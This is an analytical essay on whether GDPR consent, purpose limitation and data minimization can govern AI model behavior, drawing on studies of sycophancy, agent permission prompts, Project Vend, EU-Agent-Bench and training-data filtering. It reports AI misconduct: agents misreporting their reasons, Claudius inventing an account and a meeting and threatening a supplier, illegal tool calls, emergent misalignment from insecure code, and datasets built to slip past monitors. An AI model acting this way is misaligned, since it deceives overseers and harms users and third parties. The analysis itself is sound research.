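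People can consent to something unpredictable, as they do with surgery. A surgeon can't know which patients will get an infection, but she can explain what an infection is and roughly how many patients get one. A developer can do the same for some behavior. It can test how often its chatbot invents an answer, for example, and publish the rate. It can't do this for behavior that nobody has thought to test. And a rate measured on exam questions may be a poor guide to how often the chatbot invents answers for someone who is getting divorced.

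### The conditions for valid consent

Consent must be informed, but the information the GDPR requires is mostly about data. The hardware store could put all of it in its app and never mention that the chatbot might recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. It could add that "answers may contain mistakes", but that warning covers a misspelled street name as well as advice that produces toxic gas, so the customer learns very little from it.

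Consent must also be specific, so a company that wants data for several purposes has to let people agree to each one separately. If a user tells an agent to "deal with my email", it might archive a newsletter or accept a wedding invitation. Nobody could list every such action for her to approve in advance. The agent could instead ask before each action, which developers of coding agents have tried on a large scale.

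Consent is freely given only if people can refuse without suffering for it. An employee whose boss has connected an agent to the office calendar can't easily say no, which is a familiar problem in data protection law. The model itself can also affect a user's willingness to refuse, which is less familiar. For example, someone who depends on a companion chatbot such as Replika is in a weak position to turn down its new terms.

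Under data protection law, people must be able to withdraw consent. Withdrawal stops later uses of the data but does not make earlier ones unlawful. Similarly, a user can disconnect an AI agent, but this does not undo what it has already done, such as accepting a wedding invitation for her. The model may also change after she has agreed to use it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT much more flattering, then rolled it back within days after public complaints. People who had signed up a year earlier got the new behavior without agreeing to it.

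### Which weaknesses are new

Consent worked badly in privacy law long before chatbots. The law professor Daniel Solove set out the standard criticism in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013). People rarely read privacy notices, and they often misunderstand the ones they do read. Even a careful reader deals with too many companies to study each one's notice. She also can't tell what a company will learn by combining details that are harmless on their own, and the harm may come years later from a company she has never heard of.

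Solove did not want to abolish consent, because lawmakers would then make choices that people might prefer to make themselves. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he proposes that the law treat most consent to data use as doubtful. Such consent would give a company only limited permission, and the company would still have duties, such as not creating unreasonable risks.

Many of the old weaknesses of consent would disappear if a user had unlimited time and understood every word she read. A pizza shop that sells addresses to an insurer, for example, knows this and can tell her. The new weaknesses would remain, because a developer can't warn her about bad advice its chatbot will give in a situation nobody has tested. Solove's point about combined details falls between these cases, since a company may not know in advance what its data will reveal.

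Another new problem for our ideal reader is that a conversation with a chatbot, unlike a privacy notice, can change her judgment.

### Flattery that users prefer

The best evidence for this comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), which measured how often 11 language models approved of what users had done. On ordinary requests for advice, the models approved 48% more often than human advisers. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, although the community had decided that every poster was in the wrong.

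Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such answers affect people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of the Reddit conflicts and read either a flattering or a critical reply. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts.

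Participants nevertheless liked the flattering chatbot better. In the live conversations, they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair". Users of the critical chatbot mentioned objectivity about as often, according to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*), so people's impressions of fairness did not help them tell the two chatbots apart.

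Continued use may not show that a user consents to a model's behavior. A restaurant's regular customers probably like the food and can judge it reasonably well, but a user may keep returning to a flattering chatbot because it told her she was right to shout at her sister. Although she can stop at any time, the flattery gives her less reason to want to.

The experiments had no neutral version of the chatbot. According to the preprint, the researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the live conversations, nobody outside the chat had judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel confident. The researchers tested the models in 2025, and newer ones may flatter less. These limitations mostly affect the size of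 the effect and don't explain why people gave higher ratings to the version that left them less willing to make up with someone.

### Labels and reminders

Knowing that they are dealing with a machine may not protect people from flattery. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it was an AI trusted the source less and rated its advice lower, but flattery shifted both groups' judgment by about the same amount.

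Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, found much the same with political messages. They showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and showed the rest no label. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of those told that an AI was the author, 94.6% believed it, yet support in this group rose about as much as it did among people who saw no label. The difference was 0.11 points, well within the margin of error.

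Few people had firm opinions on the topics, and the researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages. Learning that an AI wrote an accurate argument gives a reader no strong reason to ignore it, so the result doesn't prove that people would believe a false argument labeled as AI-written. Other studies have found that labels matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes an experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they believed an AI had written them, especially compared with arguments credited to a human expert.

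Lawmakers have required more than labels for companion chatbots. Since November 2025, New York has required companies to remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California has required similar reminders for children since January 2026. The effect of one label on one message is poor evidence of how well these laws work. A reminder might help a teenager who has gradually come to treat a chatbot as a person. It would do less for a lonely adult who has always known the chatbot is a machine, and it might only hurt him.

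A warning that the AI tends to take the user's side would be more useful than a notice that she is talking to an AI. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might stop preferring flattery once they can recognize it, just as they lose trust in a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere. That is plausible, but neither set of experiments tested it. A company whose users come back for the flattery also has little reason to try such a warning.

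### Approving each action

Permission prompts in coding agents meet the GDPR's conditions for consent better than most privacy notices do, though they are not consent in the GDPR's sense. When an agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code wants to delete a file, it can show the user the exact command and wait for an answer. The request is specific and comes just before the action, and the user loses almost nothing by refusing.

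Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The company therefore had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one of the prompts each tester saw with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

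Anthropic blames "approval fatigue", which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. The numbers support this only in part. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so they got worse, but most had missed the danger from the beginning. Perhaps they couldn't tell the command was dangerous, or assumed someone else had checked it. They also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been more careless than they would be at home. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these prompts with an automated check.

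Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned permission prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a broad class of commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. In an earlier Anthropic study from 2026, new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, but they also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for newer users.

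Experienced users seem to have stopped approving an agent's actions in advance and instead rely on being able to step in, which amounts to withdrawing consent. This works well when the agent is writing a draft but badly when it is making a payment, because the money has gone by the time the user objects.

Users pay attention to some requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, though they may often do so because they want a different feature, not because they have noticed a danger. Asking people about a few decisions they understand is probably better than asking about hundreds of commands they don't. But approving a sensible plan doesn't protect a user from a dangerous step that the agent adds later.

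### One mailbox and 2,000 correspondents

All of these studies concern the person using the model. Suppose Nadia connects an agent to her private mailbox, which contains messages from 2,000 people, including her dentist, her landlord, an old friend and a colleague who once wrote to her about his drinking. Nadia consents by clicking "allow", but the people who wrote to her have not consented.

In its *DPC statement on AI agents* of December 4, 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission pointed out that people who message an AI agent's user probably don't know that the agent exists or that it may read their messages. Several technology companies had planned to train their models on data that agents took from private messages, but promised not to after discussions with the commission. The commission holds that such training does not comply with the GDPR.

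In November, X had already suspended training models on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X confirmed this after Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked it to stop, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report. In August 2024, X agreed to suspend its use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok after the commission went to the High Court, according to the commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024).

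Asking the correspondents for consent would hardly have worked. The company behind Nadia's agent would have had to email all 2,000, using their addresses for a purpose they had not expected, and most would not have replied. If her colleague had refused, the agent could have skipped his messages, but it would still have found his words quoted in other people's replies.

His refusal would also do little to keep other people's agents from reading his emails. If he writes to 50 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of connecting an agent, the chance that none of them does is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Unless he stops sending email, there is about a 92% chance that at least one agent can read what he writes.

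Software can protect him somewhat better. The messaging app Signal has begun to block screenshots by default, according to Skai.gr's *AI Agents στα κινητά τηλέφωνα* (2026), a Greek news report on phone agents. This would stop an agent that works by capturing the screen, without anyone having to read a notice. But Nadia can change the default on her phone.

The companies' promises help the 2,000 correspondents more than a consent form would have, because they protect people who have never heard of the agent. However, the statement expressly covers only training. It makes a future model less likely to repeat the colleague's message to a stranger, but today's agent could still open that message while preparing a summary for Nadia's team and give the colleague's drinking as a reason a project is late. The commission says it will continue to examine other data protection issues with agents.

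Even if all 2,000 people had agreed to let the agent read their messages, they would not have agreed to this behavior, because neither they nor the company could have known about it.

### People with no link to any user

A model can also harm people it holds no information about, unlike Nadia's correspondents, who appear in her mailbox. Suppose a farmer asks an agent to set up his sprayer for the season. The agent misreads the herbicide label and sets the dose ten times too high, and the wind carries the herbicide into the next garden, where it kills the neighbor's tomatoes. She has never used the agent, written to the farmer or appeared in any file the agent opened. No notice would have reached her, and the GDPR has no role for her because nobody processed her data.

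Flattery can also harm people outside the conversation. In the experiments with imagined conflicts, participants read either a critical or a flattering reply, then wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute. In their letters, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Nobody received these letters, but if real conversations have a similar effect, chatbots are making some people less likely to receive an apology. Those people can't withdraw consent to a conversation they don't know about.

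Consent has never been the main protection for people in the neighbor's position. The law protects pedestrians from a truck's brakes failing without asking them to accept the risk. It requires the manufacturer to test the brakes and the owner to maintain them, and makes someone pay if they fail anyway. The risks from a model that acts outside a conversation are more like those from a truck than those from a customer list.

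### Notices for experts and the other legal bases

Defenders of notice can answer that regulators and researchers read notices too. A regulator can compare what a company says with what it does, and the FTC can treat a false promise as deception. If a developer claimed that its chatbot rarely approves of harmful actions, anyone could test the claim with the 6,560 statements about harmful or irresponsible acts that Cheng and colleagues compiled. The models they tested endorsed 47% of these acts on average, counting only answers that clearly took a side.

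Business customers are also in a better position than Nadia. A hospital that wants an agent for 3,000 employees can pay someone to read the documents, demand test results, write limits into the contract or choose another supplier. Its consent may be reasonably well informed. But a notice that lists only the data the agent collects would do little to help the hospital find out how often the agent books the wrong patient. This is a good argument for publishing information about behavior, but most of what the GDPR requires in a notice is about data.

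Defenders of the GDPR can also point out that consent is only one of its six legal bases. The company behind Nadia's agent would probably rely on legitimate interests to process her correspondents' data. It would then have to weigh its interests against theirs, taking into account what they could reasonably expect. It might therefore limit how far back the agent can read, or keep the agent out of messages unrelated to the task. The correspondents could object, but only if they found out that their data was being processed. A data protection authority can also reject the company's reasoning without a complaint from any of them.

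However, a company's legitimate interests are not enough for the colleague's message about his drinking. Health information is sensitive data under Article 9, which requires explicit consent or another exception from a short list that does not include legitimate interests. Read strictly, this could make it very hard to offer an agent for private email, since almost every mailbox contains something about somebody's health. In its statement, the commission warns of "significant risks" when agents come across such data.

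Solove's murky consent fits model behavior quite well because it doesn't let a company use doubtful consent to excuse an unreasonable risk. Nadia could still choose her agent and decide what it may read, but the company would remain responsible for how it behaves. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to consider requiring tests for flattery before a model is released. These tests wouldn't depend on users recognizing the flattery, and could also help the sister who is owed an apology.

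## Whether a stated purpose can limit a general-purpose model or agent

Purpose limitation applies even if nobody reads the notice or agrees to it, so it could protect people like Nadia's correspondents, who never had a chance to refuse. Whether it can also restrain a model depends on how precisely the company can state the purpose and whether that statement affects what the model does.

### The compatibility test

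A company can reuse personal data for a new purpose if people consent, a law allows it, or the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Compatibility depends on the five factors in Article 6(4) of the GDPR, which the Law Society of Ireland's *Subjects’ data and GDPR* lists.

Suppose the hardware store has customers' addresses for deliveries and wants to train a model on them to recommend products. The two purposes are weakly linked, because delivering an order doesn't require predicting what the customer will buy next. Customers gave their addresses at the checkout, where few people expect a shop to profile them. But addresses are not usually sensitive data, and a bad recommendation has mild consequences. The store could also add safeguards, such as training on postal districts instead of full addresses.

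The regulation sets no weights for the factors, so two careful lawyers could disagree about the store. The EU's Court of Justice has made the test somewhat stricter. In a 2023 judgment quoted in Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, it required that the purposes have "a concrete, coherent and sufficiently close link" and that the new use respect people's legitimate expectations. The UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* now has its own test in Article 8A.

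Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose Limitation and Machine Learning under the GDPR*, argue that a company must always compare a new purpose with the original one. If a store compared each new purpose only with the previous one, it could move in small steps from using customer data for deliveries to recommending products, then to guessing who is about to renovate, and then to finding customers for a mortgage broker. Funta and Kohlenz add that passing this compatibility test does not supply a legal basis, so the store would still need one for the new use.

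### Too broad or too narrow

The compatibility test works only if the original purpose is specific enough to compare with other purposes. Suppose a dental practice gives its patients an AI agent and states the purpose as "provide an AI assistant". Booking a checkup, explaining a bill and guessing from a patient's messages how much she can afford to pay could all count as providing the assistant. Nothing the agent did would look like a new purpose, so the practice would never need to apply the test.

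If the practice writes "book appointments" instead, the statement will probably be false within hours, because patients will ask other questions, such as which painkiller they can take with their blood pressure tablets.

In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) points out that using an agent "is not a purpose in itself". If an agent replaces the person who books a company's travel, the purpose is still to arrange travel. The dental practice could likewise write "arrange appointments and answer patients' questions about their dental care", which covers the painkiller but not the guess about money. This approach works for an agent with a specific task, but a company that sells a general assistant to the public can't name one, because its customers decide what the assistant is for.

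Developers of general-purpose models have the same difficulty earlier, when they train the model. The ICO's *Generative AI second call for evidence* (2024) treats training a model and building an application on it as separate purposes. It warns that "developing a generative AI model" is a very broad purpose, and that developers who rely on it will struggle to show why they need particular kinds of data. Developers replied that they could hardly be more explicit when the later uses were open-ended. Some civil society groups thought that nobody could state a specific purpose at that stage. The ICO's *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024) kept the original position. Respondents of all kinds had asked for examples of a purpose that would be specific enough, but the ICO said only that it would consider providing some.

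Bhatti (2024), in *Comments to the ICO on Generative AI*, proposed applying purpose limitation only to organizations that fine-tune a model for deployment, on the grounds that the uses of a general-purpose model are unknown by definition. That would suit a bank that adapts a model to sort complaints. It would help less with a general-purpose agent, because the company that deploys it often doesn't know what users will ask for. The proposal would also exempt the original training from purpose limitation.

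### The ICO's advice on agents

In January 2026 the ICO published its early thinking on agents, and listed among the new risks that organizations might set purposes too broadly so that they cover open-ended tasks and general-purpose agents. The main chapter, *Data protection and privacy risks*, says organizations must still have a clear purpose and explain it, including for data the agent collects while it runs. It also warns that an agent might look for new personal information about someone without their knowledge, or reuse information collected for another purpose.

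Most of the practical advice is about design. An organization should choose an agent's tools and databases carefully, and not give it access to information just because it might be useful one day. The agent can ask a human before it opens personal records, and a user can set a spending limit above which it must ask. Some of those the ICO consulted wanted to expand access gradually, as an agent proves reliable, while others wanted to give agents more access from the start because they work better with more context.

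The report does not say how narrow a purpose has to be. It also doesn't set out detailed mitigations, as the law-firm site Data Protection Report (2026) notes. The site adds that an agent might act in unexpected ways even while complying with its instructions. A clearer purpose would do little to prevent this.

### Three meanings of "purpose"

When an agent is involved, "purpose" can mean at least three things. The controller's purpose is the organization's reason for processing personal data. The user's task is what someone asks the agent to do. The model's goal is the outcome its actions tend to produce, whether or not anyone asked for it. A model can have a goal in this sense without being conscious or intending anything.

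At the dental practice, the controller's purpose is to arrange appointments. When a patient cancels, the receptionist asks the agent to offer the slot to whoever needs it most. But training rewarded the model for filling slots quickly. The agent offers the slot to a patient who always replies within minutes, and tells the receptionist that it chose the patient based on need.

Purpose limitation concerns whether the practice used patients' data for something other than arranging appointments. The practice did not, because the agent read the waiting list and sent a message, which is what the practice said the data was for. The problem was that the model's goal differed from the receptionist's task, and purpose limitation does not cover that difference. The practice may have treated the other patients unfairly, but that would breach a different principle.

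Data can also be used for an unstated purpose without any alignment failure. If the receptionist asks the agent which patients live on her ex-husband's street, and the agent tells her, she has misused the data for a purpose the practice never stated, but the agent has done exactly what she asked.

Purpose limitation can apply to an alignment failure only when the model's goal leads it to use personal data in a new way. Suppose a medical practice's agent starts reading patients' payment records to predict who will reply fastest. This new use probably fails the compatibility test, and the practice is responsible even though none of its staff asked for it.

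The AEPD lists misalignment among the threats from agents, and defines it as an agent pursuing goals that diverge from those of the user, the organization or the law. It gives malicious advice as an example. A defender of data protection law could cite this to argue that regulators already think about models' goals. But the AEPD treats misalignment as a risk to manage, not as a breach of purpose limitation, and its guidance doesn't cover agents that process no personal data.

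### A shop with a clear purpose

Anthropic's vending machine experiment is a useful test because it gave the model a very clear purpose. In *Project Vend* (June 2025), Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs told a Claude model that it owned the machine, that its task was to make a profit by selling popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The model, nicknamed Claudius, ran the shop for about a month.

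Selling snacks to colleagues is lawful. If the shop had needed a privacy notice, the notice could have stated that Claudius used employees' messages to take orders, set prices and arrange deliveries. That would have been true even while Claudius was losing money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount although they made up nearly all its customers. When one of them questioned this, it said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

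Claudius also told people things that weren't true. For a while it asked customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It invented a conversation with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, and when an employee there said no such person existed, it threatened to find another restocking service. After claiming to be human, it wrote in its notes that Anthropic's security team had met with it and told it this was an April Fool's joke. The meeting never took place, but Claudius gave puzzled employees that explanation.

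Anthropic speculated that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to customers' requests. If so, the model's goal was closer to pleasing whoever was asking than to making a profit, which was the task the user had set. That would explain the discounts, but not the invented account or the meeting, which pleased nobody and look more like errors. Anthropic said it did not understand what had set off the episode in which Claudius claimed to be human.

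Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase, which used newer models and added shops in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic also added a second AI agent as chief executive, which set sales targets and told Claudius to be disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic concluded that the shop might have become profitable despite the chief executive.

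Changing the steps Claudius had to take seems to have helped more than repeating the shop's purpose in stronger language. Claudius now had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, and it could always see what it had paid for each item. But Anthropic changed many things at once, and employees had grown tired of asking for discounts, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

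A lawful purpose didn't guarantee lawful actions either. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

### Breaking the rules on ordinary requests

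In Project Vend, the agent kept to the controller's purpose but failed in other ways. Agents can also break data protection rules without being asked to. Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *EU-Agent-Bench* with 600 requests. To produce them, they wrote 60 and had a language model generate variations. The requests cover data protection, copyright, competition, discrimination, consumer protection and scientific misconduct.

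In the test's data protection scenario, an agent helps a car insurer process dashcam footage. In one request, an employee asks for a summary of an accident, including relevant sounds. The agent can use its audio tool to detect only horns and collisions, or it can also turn on voice detection, which counts as illegal in the test. In another request, which is closer to purpose limitation, the insurer asks for reports on five past customers to check the quality of its accident reports, and the agent fails if it includes their personal data.

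The researchers ran each request ten times on each of seven models. A run counted as legal only if none of the agent's tool calls contained a forbidden setting. They excluded runs in which the model never used the required tool. The results below are averages over all six areas of law, so they do not measure compliance with the GDPR alone.

| Model | Legal runs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
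| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.3% | 46.1–64.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.7% | 44.5–60.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 40.2–58.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 45.4% | 37.4–53.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 45.1% | 36.2–54.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 40.6% | 32.3–49.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 38.1% | 29.0–47.3% |

Even the best model made at least one illegal call in about 45% of runs. The intervals overlap, so the ranking means little. The largest of the three Qwen models did worse than the smallest. Lichkovski and colleagues also added the text of the relevant laws to Gemini's instructions, which made almost no difference.

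The test probably exaggerates how often agents break the law. The insurer's agent had instructions to be as comprehensive as possible and not to ask for permission, which encourages it to switch everything on. The researchers acknowledge that an insurer might have a legal basis for some of the forbidden steps, such as a contract or a legitimate interest. A few of the requests are also less innocent than the rest, including one about selling policyholders' data to another company with their consent. In the worst category, only about 30% of the runs with reworded requests counted, because the others didn't use the required tool. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

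The benchmark nevertheless gives some evidence that a clear purpose alone doesn't control an agent. The insurer's agent had a clear purpose, to help process claims, and the extra data it collected could pass as part of that job. Most of these failures concern data minimization more than purpose. An insurer could prevent the failure involving voices quite easily by removing voice detection from the tool.

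### Enforcing a purpose through tools

That remedy is the best argument for applying purpose limitation to agents. A company can turn its stated purpose into tools and permissions, which hold whatever the model's goal turns out to be. If the dental practice's agent can't open payment records, it can't use them to predict who will reply quickly. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius a web browser but no way to pay, so every purchase had to involve a human.

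The AEPD recommends a minimum standard called the "Rule of 2", adapted from browser security. An agent working without human supervision should have at most two of these three abilities: taking in unchecked material, reaching sensitive information, and acting automatically. An agent that answers the dental practice's email could have all three, because anyone can write to it, it can look up patients' records, and it sends replies. The practice could have a person approve the replies, or keep the agent away from the records. Either step would limit the damage if a stranger's email tricked the agent, or if the agent misbehaved without being tricked.

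Such limits can't remove the powers an agent needs for its job. Claudius had to be able to set prices, which also let it sell metal cubes at a loss. Anthropic could have prevented those losses, however much customers pleaded, by setting up the checkout to reject any price below cost. But data protection law gives no basis for requiring this, since the price of a metal cube isn't personal data. Limiting an agent this way works well for controlling model behavior, though the legal duty to do so applies only where personal data is involved.

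Proposals to attach purposes to models would not change this much, because Claudius never left its approved use.

### Purpose statements for conduct

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude come closer to addressing the model's goal. They describe how each company intends its models to behave, including whose instructions should come first when they conflict. They resemble purpose statements, but cover conduct instead of data. Their advantage over a privacy notice is that the companies use them in training, so the text can influence what the model does.

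A stated purpose doesn't always limit a model's behavior. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against flattering users when the company released an update that made ChatGPT flatter them. Critics could hold OpenAI to that rule, but the company itself decided to withdraw the update.

The company can also rewrite the document whenever it likes. The hardware store has to compare any new purpose for its customers' addresses with the original one, but a developer doesn't have to do the same before making its model more flattering or more willing to act without asking.

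Outsiders have a few ways to enforce a developer's statement of how its model should behave. A business customer can write parts of it into a contract. The FTC could use its power over deceptive claims, though this is harder with a statement of intent than with an advertisement that promises a result. A data protection authority could rely on the statement when the behavior involves personal data. In Europe, developers that sign the code of practice for powerful models must give the AI Office a specification of how they intend each model to operate, which the office could compare with test results. But the code is about systemic risks, so smaller failures, such as the discounts on metal cubes, are left to Anthropic.

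## Whether restricting data restricts behavior

Data minimization limits a company to the personal data that its stated purpose requires. The usual reason is that a company can't leak or misuse records it doesn't have. Giving an AI model less data might also make it behave better, because it learns from its training data and acts on whatever it can read while it runs. This works well when the bad behavior depends on specific facts, but much less well for tendencies such as deception, which a model can pick up from data that looks harmless.

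### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that data control works. The researchers tried to build language models with too little knowledge of biology to help anyone make a biological weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. The filter searched each document for blocklisted terms, such as "pathogen". The strictest version removed every document with two or more of these terms, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, a second program restored some flagged documents that it classified as harmless.

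The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about risky biology, in one format no better than guessing, but about as well on other subjects. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the models on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models that got their safeguards only after their original training. Machine unlearning often suppresses knowledge that is still in the weights, while a filtered model has much less of that knowledge in its weights.

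*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The study removed single words and phrases from the training data, so a biology article could lose its medical passages and keep the rest. The largest filtered model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a far weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both methods worked better on larger models. This is encouraging because the largest model tested had only 1.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

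Developers can also train a model to be bad at a subject. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi trained a model on filtered text while repeatedly adjusting it to predict medical text less accurately. Restoring the medical knowledge then took an attacker over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

Filtering helps less when a model can look things up. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models did well. An agent with web search could find such passages itself, although the person using it could find them too.

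### Kimi's hacking skills

Moonshot, a Chinese AI lab, removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data of a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to limit misuse of the downloadable version. The model appeared in Moonshot's own apps in October 2026, with the full weights due for public download by November 4. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81%, and its predecessor, K3, solved 33.3%.

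In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) explains that Moonshot removed security material from both the text the model read and the tasks it practiced, but kept general programming tasks. The model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but it was still very capable at hacking. Facts about a particular virus appear in relatively few documents, so a filter can find most of them. To attack a program, however, a model mainly has to understand how programs work, which it learns from ordinary code. To reduce Kimi's hacking ability much further, Moonshot would probably have had to make it worse at programming, which is what many of its customers want it for.

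### Dangerous data and personal data

These developers chose what to remove based on how dangerous it was, and most of it was not personal data. A data protection filter would delete the researchers' names and email addresses from a paper on how to grow a virus, but keep the method. The developers of Evo 2, a biology model that learns from genetic sequences instead of text, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Viral genomes are not personal data, so no data subject could have requested their removal.

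Minimization under the GDPR doesn't necessarily require a small training set either. *GDPR & AI*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, cites the French data protection authority as accepting that a large dataset can comply. The paper also warns of side effects, describing a filter that was meant to remove a type of identifier but also removed coordinates the model needed to learn geometry. Stressing such accidents helps the paper's case for looser rules, but any filter that works on billions of documents will cause some.

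The developers borrowed from data minimization the idea that someone should have to justify what goes into a model. They judged data by what the model could do with it, a criterion the GDPR does not contain. The EU's code of practice for the most powerful models comes closer, since it lists filtering training data as a safety measure developers can take.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for knowledge, which is precise and comes from few documents, but not for propensities, meaning what a model tends to do. A model can insult someone without the kind of specific facts it would need to explain how to grow a virus. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving.

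### Insecure code and broad misconduct

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a model can acquire bad propensities from data about something else. They further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. When they then asked the model about other things, such as how to make money quickly, it sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or lied about facts. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

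The effect was real, but its size depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on nearly identical code, but in this version the requests asked for the flaws as material for a security class. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the broad misconduct largely disappeared. The model seems to have learned less from the code than from what the code implied about its writer. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists several explanations, including that the training strengthens a misaligned "persona" already present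 in the model.

A company that searched this dataset for personal data before using it would find little or none, because the examples are about code. A search for hatred or violence would not flag them either. A security scanner would probably catch the flaws, but it would catch the same flaws in the classroom version, and its report would not indicate that the model might start praising Nazis.

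*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models can predict the effects of training data on model behavior. Each model read part of a dataset and estimated how likely training on it was to make a certain misbehavior, such as flattery, clearly more common. On a set of questions where guessing would get 50% right, GPT-5.6 Sol got 48.8% and Fable 5 got 51%. The test was hard because the researchers had written some of the datasets to get past safety monitors.

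A more structured method got 69.7%. An AI agent searched the dataset for signs of a bad trait that a model might adopt, and a simple formula combined its findings with how often each misbehavior had resulted from earlier training. Inspection can therefore help if it looks for what the examples teach. However, when the researchers took a real training set and removed the examples this method flagged, the models usually did better on multiple-choice questions but showed no clear improvement in open conversation.

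### How far the effect extends

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure code experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. GPT-4o misbehaved again, but only two of the open models did so consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They asked one of these, DeepSeek-V3.1, to finish a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. After training on secure code it wrote "end the friendship", but it described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

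The misconduct usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned to write the flawed code. In five of the seven training runs where the misconduct occurred, stopping early avoided it while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. The dataset was the same, so in these runs the developer could change the behavior without removing any data.

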